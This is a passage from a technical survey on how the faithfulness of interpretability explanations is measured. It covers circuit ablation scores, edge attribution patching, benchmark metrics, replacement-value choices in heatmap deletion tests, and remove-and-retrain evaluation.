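Wang and colleagues used an earlier, simpler method to score their circuit of 26 heads. They ablated the heads outside the circuit by replacing their activations with averages over prompts with three unrelated names. They computed these averages separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar intact. The gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the full model's 3.56 was 0.46, or 13 per cent, so they reported that the circuit achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance.

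This ratio does not correct for the fully ablated model. The correction would probably be small here, because if every head carries only average information from prompts about other people, little remains that could favour Mary over John, and $m(\varnothing)$ should be near zero.

A more important choice by Wang and colleagues was to ablate only attention heads and leave all the MLP layers running. The model could not do the task without the MLP layers after the first one. So 87 per cent is the score for 26 heads plus every MLP layer, although the explanation covers only the heads.

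The score also did not single out their circuit, since a naive version had a gap of just 0.1. The naive version lacked the heads that push against the right answer and the backup heads, which copy names only when the usual copying heads fail. Only a separate test, which removes further heads from both the circuit and the model, revealed these omissions.

### Gradients in place of ablations

Before anyone can score a circuit, someone has to find it. The direct way is to patch each edge separately and keep those with the largest effects, at a cost of 32,491 runs per prompt for GPT-2 small and far more for larger models. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all these effects together. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, with the loss $L$ defined as minus the logit difference, the estimated change in the loss is

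$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L$$

which multiplies the change that patching would make to the activation by the slope of the loss with respect to $v$'s input. The version for edges, edge attribution patching (EAP), needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. Hanna and colleagues observe that the formula is essentially the same as gradient × input, a heatmap method that multiplies each token's gradient by the difference between its embedding and a baseline.

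It also has the same flaw. Sundararajan and colleagues' toy function, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, is flat at $x = 2$. If an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching in the corrupted value lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated change is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues took over the remedy as well. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ points on the straight line between the corrupted prompt's embeddings and the clean prompt's:

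$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ now stand for the two sets of embeddings. They use five points. In the toy case, these are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, with gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.4, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an estimated drop of 0.8, reasonably close to the true 1.

The averaging also lets EAP-IG work with KL divergence, because it includes gradients at blended inputs. EAP cannot use this measure because it takes gradients only on the clean prompt. There, the unpatched model's output is compared with itself, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero for every edge.

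The guarantees of integrated gradients do not fully carry over when the method is applied inside the network. Integrated gradients ensures that scores add up to the change in output because it follows the inputs themselves along the path. EAP-IG multiplies an averaged gradient by the total change in an internal activation, which may change at an uneven rate along the path. Arora, Wu and colleagues point out that such adaptations need not satisfy the original axioms, although Seth and colleagues state that EAP-IG does. Evidence that EAP-IG is faithful therefore has to come from comparison with real ablations.

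Hanna and colleagues compared the scores from EAP and EAP-IG with the effects of exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's correlation with the exact effects was above 0.8 on all six, and EAP's was always lower. However, EAP's complete ranking of the edges was closer to the exact one. Most edges hardly matter, and EAP-IG agreed better on the top 50 or so.

A high correlation did not guarantee a good circuit either. On the indirect-object task, circuits built from exact patching quickly passed a faithfulness score of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 when measured by logit difference. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they missed the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which is essential to the task. Hanna and colleagues also warn against judging a circuit by how many components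 it shares with a known one. Their circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

Results for finer components are less encouraging. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, examined 116 learned features in GPT-2 small. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They scored each feature with integrated gradients, gradient × input and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Then they shifted each feature's activation and measured the effect on the model's choice between "wonderful" and "awful" after film-review sentences.

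When the classifier being explained was a small neural network, scores from the three gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the methods, because their scores explained a separate classifier trained on the features, while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2's own predictions. Still, agreement among gradient methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

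### Areas under faithfulness curves

A score for one circuit depends on how large the circuit is, and any circuit can reach 1 by including the whole model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore score whole rankings. They take the top 0.1 per cent of edges as a circuit, then the top 0.2 per cent, and so on through ten sizes up to 100 per cent, and plot the normalised score $f$ against the proportion $k$ of edges kept. Two areas summarise the curve:

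$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower when circuits match the full model more closely, and it penalises circuits for favouring the right answer either more or less than the model does. Mueller and colleagues separated the two because researchers had been using "faithfulness" to mean both. Only CMD measures faithfulness as this report defines it.

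The benchmark covers identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, and school science questions, in four language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted version, so all methods are tested with the same ablations.

| How the edges were ranked | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
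|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark. Circuits made of whole nodes did badly, largely because keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges. Surprisingly, exact patching scored far worse than its own approximation on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain the result. Exact patching also measures each edge's effect alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands at once.

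A shared task later that year opened the benchmark to competitors. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear winner. One team averaged the scores of several methods and raised CPR on indirect objects in GPT-2 from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose EAP-IG scores changed sign from one sample of prompts to the next. Its circuits matched the model very closely on indirect objects, with a CMD of 0.01 for Qwen, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama their CMD was 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

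A CPR of 2.43 is a reason for caution, because circuits that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of about 1. Suppose a ranking's circuits score 0 with up to 20 per cent of the edges, 6 with 50 per cent and 1 with all of them. Its CPR is 2.65, far above 1, but its CMD is 2.35, which is worse than random.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) currently leads the official leaderboard with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its method learns a single ordering of the components by gradient descent. Each training step draws a random circuit size, mostly overwrites the components ranked below the cut-off, and adjusts the ordering to increase the logit difference. CPR averages nearly the same quantity, so the method has much the same advantage on this benchmark as RISE had on deletion tests. The method is also related to the gradient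 methods, because a single step of training from scratch yields, on average, a form of integrated gradients.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues criticise CPR because logit differences have no upper limit, so overshooting at some circuit sizes can hide failure at others. They also object that the area is linear in circuit size, so half of it comes from circuits with more than 50 per cent of the edges, which are too large to be readable explanations. A random ordering scores about 0.25 because the curve climbs to 1 at the end. They propose counting how often the right answer beats the wrong one, and taking the area on a logarithmic scale of size so that small circuits carry more weight.

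Vaidyanathan and colleagues also use a logarithmic scale. On the benchmark's public test set, one run of their method, which scores sets of components together, beat the published Matryoshka circuits on CMD, kill and task-specific damage. The leaderboard's large gains in CPR thus show that methods have become better at finding components that promote an answer, but are weak evidence of better explanations.

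### Heatmap tests and circuit tests side by side

Most of this machinery has a counterpart in heatmap evaluation.

| For heatmaps | For circuits | What both give |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (delete the unselected words) | Ablating the complement | Whether the selected part alone preserves the output |
| Comprehensiveness (delete the selected words) | Ablating the circuit | Whether removing the selected part destroys the output |
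| Deletion curve | Faithfulness curve across circuit sizes | Whether a ranking puts the parts that matter first |
| Occlusion | Patching one component | The effect of a single part |
| Gradient × input | Attribution patching | An estimate of that effect from one gradient |
| Integrated gradients | EAP-IG | An estimate from gradients along a path |

Some heatmap scores match circuit scores exactly. Huang and Chan's sufficiency score divides by the damage from zeroing every token, so it is the normalised circuit score with output distance in place of logit difference. Their comprehensiveness score matches kill in the same way. The curves match more loosely. A faithfulness curve plots the score as the highest-ranked components are added to an ablated model, so it is closer to an insertion curve than to a deletion curve. The circuit equivalent of a deletion curve would be kill plotted against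 circuit size.

Each heatmap explains a single input, but a circuit has to explain the model's behavior on all the prompts of a task. The circuit's score is an average over those prompts, so it can be good even if the circuit fails on some of them.

Zhang and colleagues use parallels like these to argue that heatmaps and circuits are one kind of explanation. Both divide credit for an output, heatmaps among input features and circuits among components. Researchers in both fields assign this credit by perturbation, gradients or linear approximation. COAR, the counterpart of LIME, fits a linear model to the effects of removing components, and researchers have also applied Shapley values to neurons. Zhang and colleagues expect more such transfers. They note that the fields also share problems, such as heavy computation, results that vary between runs, and measures of quality that disagree. They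 acknowledge an opposing view, that the fields have different aims and have benefited from developing separately. The history of EAP-IG supports their own view, because Hanna and colleagues recognised a known flaw in an existing formula and found the fix in the heatmap literature.

Circuit tests can be more informative than heatmap tests, even though they share a technique, because interventions inside the network can separate pathways that deletions from the input cannot. Suppose the second "John" in the flowers prompt influences the output by two routes, one adding 3 to the logit difference and the other subtracting 2. Deleting the word shows only the net effect of 1, while patching one route at a time shows both effects.

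Wang and colleagues used this ability to find out whether the heads that detect the repeated name pass later heads the name itself or the position where it first occurred. When they patched in these heads' outputs from prompts where that position was different, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the later heads directly. With outputs from prompts that had other names in the same positions, the loss was under 8 per cent. So the heads pass on mainly the position. Editing the prompt could also change the position, but the edit would also reach every other head, and the experimenter could not tell which route had caused the loss.

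Even an edge can be too coarse for this purpose because many paths run through it, so one entry in the shared task scored complete paths from input to output. It matched the best CMD on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, at 0.02, but did worse in Qwen, at 0.57.

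## Whether the scores rank explanations consistently

Every test of this kind overwrites something, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement value. That choice can decide which of two explanations scores better, even in a model simple enough to understand completely. Take

$$f = 2a + 5b$$

with $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, so that the output is 13. Replacing $a$ with zero lowers the output by 8 and replacing $b$ with zero lowers it by 5, so $a$ looks more important. Now suppose that $a$ averages 3.5 over the data and $b$ averages 0. Replacing each with its average lowers the output by $2(4 - 3.5) = 1$ and $5(1 - 0) = 5$, so $b$ looks more important. Both calculations are correct. Most of the 8 comes from the level that $a$ has on almost any input, and replacing it with the average leaves that level in place.

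If $a$ and $b$ are pixels, the results of deletion tests reverse in the same way. When deleted pixels are replaced with zeros, the output goes 13, 5, 0 for a heatmap that ranks $a$ first and 13, 8, 0 for one that ranks $b$ first. When they are replaced with averages, it goes 13, 12, 7 for the first heatmap and 13, 8, 7 for the second. A lower curve is better, so the first heatmap scores better with zeros and the second scores better with averages.

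If $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two attention heads and $f$ is the logit difference, the same sums rank two circuits. These are their normalised scores:

| Circuit | Other head set to zero | Other head set to its average |
|---|---|---|
| Head $a$ only | 8/13 = **0.62** | (8 − 7)/(13 − 7) = 0.17 |
| Head $b$ only | 5/13 = 0.38 | (12 − 7)/(13 − 7) = **0.83** |

### Heatmap rankings under different replacement values

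The ranking of heatmap methods also depends on the replacement value in real image classifiers. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 heatmap methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using the classifier ResNet50. They tested 11 replacement values, including zero, a random colour, noise, the average colour of the dataset or of the image, and the image's own pixels in shuffled order. The ranking changed so much from one value to another that a researcher could favour a chosen method by picking the value that suited it. Deletion rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier.

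Picard and colleagues explain the problem using linear models, where they can work out the best ranking exactly. If the output is a weighted sum of features $x_i$ with weights $w_i$, setting a feature to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. The deletion score is therefore lowest when the experimenter removes features in decreasing order of $w_i x_i$. Gradient × input, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all produce this order here. A plain gradient map ranks features by $w_i$ alone and can get the order wrong. More generally, replacing each feature with some value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which equals the integrated gradients score with baseline $r$. The choice of replacement value therefore determines which baseline gives the best deletion score.

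They also consider a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of overwriting it, and state that gradient maps are optimal for this test. This result has the wrong sign. The noise averages one half, so adding it raises the output by $w_i/2$ on average, and the lowest deletion score comes from starting with the *smallest* weight. In the example above, disturbing $b$ first gives average outputs of 13, 15.5 and 16.5, while disturbing $a$ first gives 13, 14 and 16.5. Gradient maps would be optimal if the test subtracted the noise. The general conclusion still holds, because the best order under this test depends on the weights alone and not on $w_i x_i$.

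Insertion scores ranked the methods more consistently for ResNet50, though less so for the vision transformer. This stability is not very reassuring, because an insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and about 80 per cent of the score accumulates while the image is still off-distribution. The heatmap that gets the classifier out of that state fastest scores highest, which may have little to do with how the classifier handles normal photographs. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to cancel the effect of the replacement value. Picard and colleagues tried this with 10 replacement values and 12 methods, and the rankings still changed.

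Picard and colleagues argue that a good replacement value should remove information without making the image too unlike the training data, and they found that the common ones achieve one at the expense of the other. ResNet50 confidently assigned classes to most images made of nothing but replacement values, so an image that looks blank to a person may not be blank to a classifier. Filling the gap with a realistic generated patch also fails, because the patch can restore the deleted information. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator filling in the deleted snow will paint more snow. They instead use an image optimised to produce zero activations just before the classifier's last layer. This image must be computed separately for each network. It balances the two aims better, but this doesn't prove that the resulting ranking is correct.

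### Disagreement between images and between scores

Averages over thousands of images can also hide disagreement about individual images. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, treated heatmap scores like psychological tests, which cannot be valid unless they give consistent results. They compared four heatmap methods on a small classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. As a control, they added an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network.

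When they removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient × input scored best with the dataset's mean colour as the replacement, and SHAP scored best with random colours. They then removed the *least* relevant pixels first, so a good heatmap should make the output fall slowly. Both replacement values then gave the same ranking, roughly the reverse of the earlier ones. The edge detector was among the two best methods and gradient × input came last. The edge detector does not use the network, so its heatmaps cannot be faithful to it. It does well because it assigns low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and overwriting these removes little that the classifier could use.

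To measure how far the images agree on the ranking of the methods, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings for every image give 1 and random rankings give 0. The highest value they found was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often want. Even this was flattering, because the edge detector's fairly predictable position raised the agreement. Without it, the highest value was 0.37. The average scores themselves were precise, since they came from 10,000 images, but they were a poor guide to which heatmap to trust on the next image. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present their results as proof that such scores *can* be unreliable, not that they always are.

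Some disagreement has nothing to do with noise. The four-feature model that Shanklin and colleagues built has an output of 20, and removing features 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. With only two features left, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. They scored three heatmaps, taking the top two features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

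| Heatmap | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The heatmap in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing each single feature, yet the two features it ranks highest are nearly useless by themselves. Infidelity here depends only on inputs with one feature missing. Sufficiency depends on the output with just the chosen pair, and comprehensiveness on the output with just the other pair. Little can be inferred from a model's behaviour on one of these inputs about its behaviour on the others, so the scores can disagree even when each is measured precisely. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the scores test different claims.

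### Six choices behind a circuit score

A circuit test involves even more decisions. Miller and colleagues identify six choices that together define an ablation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or learned features |
| What to cut | Whole components, single edges, or complete paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt |
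| Token positions | All of them, or only those that the circuit's description specifies |
| Direction | Destroying the signal in a clean run, or restoring it in a corrupted run |
| What to overwrite | The circuit, or its complement |

They compared seven published studies and found no two that had made the same six choices.

To see how much this matters, they varied the test on Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit while keeping the circuit fixed. The published 87 per cent came from replacing whole heads with averages, separately for each token position. Cutting edges instead gave substantially higher scores. Using values from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Overwriting every token position also lowered them. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100 per cent, and others gave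 scores below zero, where the circuit ranks John above Mary.

Cutting edges at specific token positions gave the most worrying result, a median score well over 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, so this test fits their claim best. Ablating whole heads is more lenient, because it leaves every connection between the circuit's heads in place.

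Smaller details also affected the scores, which were higher for prompts that name the subject first, as the flowers prompt does, than for prompts that name the indirect object first. Scores rose too when the replacement value was averaged over more prompts, probably because an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names.

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a small model with only attention layers. When they cut edges, this circuit did much better with averages as the replacement than with values from another prompt. The other circuit helps Pythia 2.8B, a language model, recall which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When all of this model's activations were replaced with averages, it answered correctly about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they were replaced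 with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never correct, because the patch pushed it towards a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0 per cent with this replacement. This does not refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to locate where the recall happens, but it shows that patching can add misleading information as well as remove useful information.

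These experiments mostly compare scores for a single circuit. The ranking of different circuits can also change under optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with the constant that least harms the model's performance, instead of using one of the usual replacements.

### Averaging over prompts

Even with all six choices fixed, the score depends on how the researcher averages over prompts. Suppose there are only two:

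| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

The circuit is too weak on one prompt and too strong on the other. Dividing its average by the full model's gives 2.25/2.25, or 100 per cent, which makes the circuit look perfect because the errors cancel. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives 187.5 per cent.

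Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. This is equivalent to averaging the individual ratios with weights proportional to the full model's logit difference, so a prompt on which that difference is close to zero gets little weight. The mean of ratios weights all prompts equally, and dividing by a difference close to zero can make a prompt's ratio enormous. This is presumably why Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. When they averaged the ratios, the indirect-object circuit's score was substantially higher than with the published method.

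The choice between the ratio of averages and the mean of ratios can also reverse a ranking. A rival circuit with logit differences of 3.6 and 0.45 would score 90 per cent by either method. That is further from 100 per cent than the score of the circuit in the table under the ratio of averages, but much closer under the mean of ratios. The rival matches the model more closely on each prompt.

Even the middle half of the prompts, which excludes outliers, covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

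### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues examined whether all these tests are imperfect measurements of a single correct circuit. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so they knew its algorithm exactly.

The program, X-Proportion, reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The network has two layers, but it uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's attention head. One edge runs directly from the input to this head. The head uses only the position of each character from this edge, and the positions are the same for every string.

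If the experimenter replaces the value on this edge with the value from another string, the position information stays the same, so the output does not change and the edge does not belong in the circuit. If the experimenter replaces the value with zero, the position information disappears and the head fails, so the edge does belong in the circuit. Even someone who knows the whole program cannot say which circuit is correct without deciding whether keeping track of position is part of the task.

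This had already made three circuit-finding algorithms look less accurate than they were. Conmy and colleagues had tested them on X-Proportion and on a second compiled model, which reverses a list. The algorithms searched using values from other inputs or an approximation of them, but they were scored against reference circuits containing the edges that matter under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work with edges instead of whole components, then scored all three against the circuits that matter under resampling. All three recovered these reference circuits perfectly.

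### Circuits from resampled prompts

The choice of prompts affects which circuit a researcher finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. An edge's effect varied considerably across prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. When they estimated the effects from gradients, using edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So some of the variation comes from the model itself, and the approximation adds more.

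They then drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. To compare two circuits with edge sets $E_i$ and $E_j$, they divided the number of shared edges by the number of edges in either, a measure called the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|E_i \cap E_j|}{|E_i \cup E_j|}$$

The index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72 per cent of their edges. Circuits were more stable across newly generated datasets, where the index averaged 0.790. Oddly, new prompts changed the circuits less than reshuffling the old ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the choice of individual edges.

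Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. On a task where Llama 3.2 1B Instruct has to name a year later than a given one, two combinations of settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The circuits shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Yet their error rates, the share of inputs on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's, were 0.19 and 0.20. The two circuits are therefore nearly equal in measured faithfulness, although they place the computation in very different parts of the model.

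However, many of the circuits in this study were poor. On the indirect-object task in the same Llama model, they had between 3 and 12 edges, and their predictions differed from the full model's on 69 to 82 per cent of inputs. Swapping one edge in such a small circuit changes the Jaccard index greatly, and it is unsurprising that circuits this inaccurate differ from one another. The results are a good reason to report stability, as Méloux and colleagues recommend, but they do not show how stable a larger and more accurate circuit would be.

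### Margins of error

Part of the disagreement between scores may be due to chance, and statistics can measure that part. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a faithfulness score as an estimate of an average over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, both of which the researcher has to declare. It then puts a confidence interval around the estimate.

For scores between 0 and 1, a standard 95 per cent interval after $n$ tests extends

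$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

to either side, or 0.03 after 2,000 tests. This is valid only if the researcher fixes $n$ in advance. In practice people watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing, which makes the interval too optimistic. Asiaee instead uses intervals that hold at every sample size at once. The simplest version widens the margin to 0.07, but a version that takes advantage of the low variance of the scores narrows it to about 0.005.

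Asiaee applied this to five circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, which all scored between 0.959 and 0.972. The intervals for the circuits with 3 and 7 heads overlap, so the difference between their scores may be due to chance. With the narrower intervals, 102 tests were enough to establish that the largest circuit scores at least 0.90.

A precise score can still come from an undemanding test. Asiaee tested the circuits by denoising, the more lenient test of sufficiency, and three name-copying heads alone scored 0.964. The method also clips each score to between 0 and 1, so a circuit that overshoots on every prompt gets a perfect score. If the logit difference of the corrupted run is zero, the two prompts in the earlier table score 0.75 and 1 after clipping, an average of 87.5 per cent. The same pair of results can therefore give 100, 187.5 or 87.5 per cent,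 depending on how the score is calculated.

Another experiment shows how much the conclusion depends on the interventions. Asiaee compressed one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits from 512 units to as few as 64, using several methods. Each test replaced some of the units' values with those from another image and checked whether the compressed network still gave the same answer as the original. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the best method with 256 units agreed with the original on 99 per cent of tests. With a 50 per cent chance, it agreed on 69 per cent. That fall is much too large to be chance, and more testing would not remove it. At 128 units, two methods scored 0.956 and 0.917 with few swaps, and 0.483 and 0.493 with many, but the second gap is far smaller than the margin of error of 0.046, so the change in order is not evidence of a real reversal.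 Asiaee acknowledges that a margin of error does not show whether the score captures the mechanism.

### Is a changed score a changed question?

Miller and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the choice of ablation is part of the task. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all. Replacing activations with their averages over prompts with the same grammar leaves that mechanism working, so the circuit only has to explain how the model chooses between Mary and John. A circuit can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other without contradiction.

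This is convincing for X-Proportion and for $f = 2a + 5b$, where one can state both questions and see why the answers differ, but it does not justify every discrepancy. Averaging over seven prompts instead of a hundred gives a less reliable estimate of the replacement value, and there is no question about the model that the smaller sample answers better. When a circuit's description specifies edges, the test should cut edges rather than whole heads, as Miller and colleagues insist, so the score of over 100 per cent counts against the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. Some interventions also test things that few people would want to know, such as whether a circuit for recalling sports can overcome a patch that favours the wrong sport.

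The argument could also protect circuits from any bad result, since a defender can always say that a low score came from testing a different claim. The defence is legitimate only if the researcher specifies the ablation as part of the claim before seeing the score. For example, "these heads identify the indirect object" might be narrowed to "with the grammar held fixed, these heads are enough to choose between the two names". That claim fails if the circuit scores low on the specified test, and a high score doesn't show that the circuit would also do well under zero ablation.

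Heatmap researchers can sometimes also use the purpose of an explanation to narrow the choice of replacement value. Shanklin and colleagues discuss American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. One proposed procedure replaces an applicant's details with those of an approved reference applicant and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of granting it, so the replacement values should come from someone who was approved, preferably someone who barely qualified.

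Whether a notice of "principal reasons" is faithful depends on whether the phrase means the largest shares of the total or the most useful things to correct. These can differ if, for example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason.

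Photographs rarely come with a comparison as clear as an approved applicant. Grey, noise and shuffled pixels are all attempts to remove the information from part of an image, and few people specifically want to know what a classifier would do if a dog's ear were grey instead of shuffled. When these replacements produce different rankings, it is more natural to conclude that the measurement has failed than that Picard and colleagues asked 11 different questions. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of reference is part of the claim or a source of error, and think the answer depends on the setting.

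Circuit researchers have an advantage here because their corrupted prompt changes the names but keeps the grammar. This does not depend on working inside the network, so a heatmap test on text could do the same by replacing "John" with another name instead of deleting it. Its score would then concern the choice between names. But heatmap methods often have a built-in baseline, such as the black image in integrated gradients. Ranking methods with different built-in baselines means comparing explanations of different things, whichever replacement value the test uses.

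## Testing a model in states it never reaches on its own

Deleting a pixel or overwriting an attention head removes information from the model, and it may also put the model in a state it never encountered in training. Either effect could cause the output to drop. A photograph with half its pixels painted grey looks unlike anything in the training set, so a classifier may fail on it even if the grey covers only sky. A heatmap that ranked the sky highest would then appear faithful, whether or not the classifier normally relies on the sky.

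Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by training a new model on the damaged inputs, by looking for replacement values that disturb the model less, and by building models for which missing inputs are normal.

### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The experimenter computes a heatmap for every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30 per cent, with the average colour. The experimenter then trains a new network with the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because this network was trained on images with grey patches, the patches themselves should not cause errors. Any loss of accuracy should come from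 the missing information, and better heatmaps should cause larger losses.

A control experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows how much retraining matters. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a network trained on intact images fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, while a network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the first network could not use it.

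They then ran the test on 18 heatmap methods and variants with three collections of photographs, training five networks for every method and every degree of damage. Gradient maps and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both combine 15 gradient-based maps, each from a copy of the image with a little noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did worse than a single map and took 15 times as much computation.

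### The retrained network is a different network

A heatmap explains the original network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of a new one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds, however, we can conclude little about the original network. Suppose it identifies a bird by its beak, although the feet would have worked just as well. A faithful heatmap marks the beak, but when ROAR deletes it, the new network learns to use the feet, and the heatmap scores no better than a random one. Hooker and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in accuracy as more pixels are removed, which would show that the last of several interchangeable features is gone. This detects redundancy in the data but doesn't identify which of those features the original network used.

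The same difficulty affects the artificial data they used to check the test. Each example has 16 features, generated by

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

and the label says whether $z$ is positive. Only four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ differ from zero, so only four features contain any information about the label. Hooker and colleagues ranked the other twelve first, as the worst possible explanation. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly as these features went. With retraining, accuracy held until the twelve were gone and the informative features started to disappear. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR.

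But the random disturbance $\eta$ enters all 16 features and is about ten times as large as the signal. A least-squares model will generally put weight on the twelve "uninformative" features because they help it subtract $\eta$ from the other four. The original model depends on them, so the early fall in accuracy was a correct result. The retrained model cancels $\eta$ using the four informative features alone. The ranking is partly defensible as a description of the model but terrible as a description of the data, which is how ROAR tests it.

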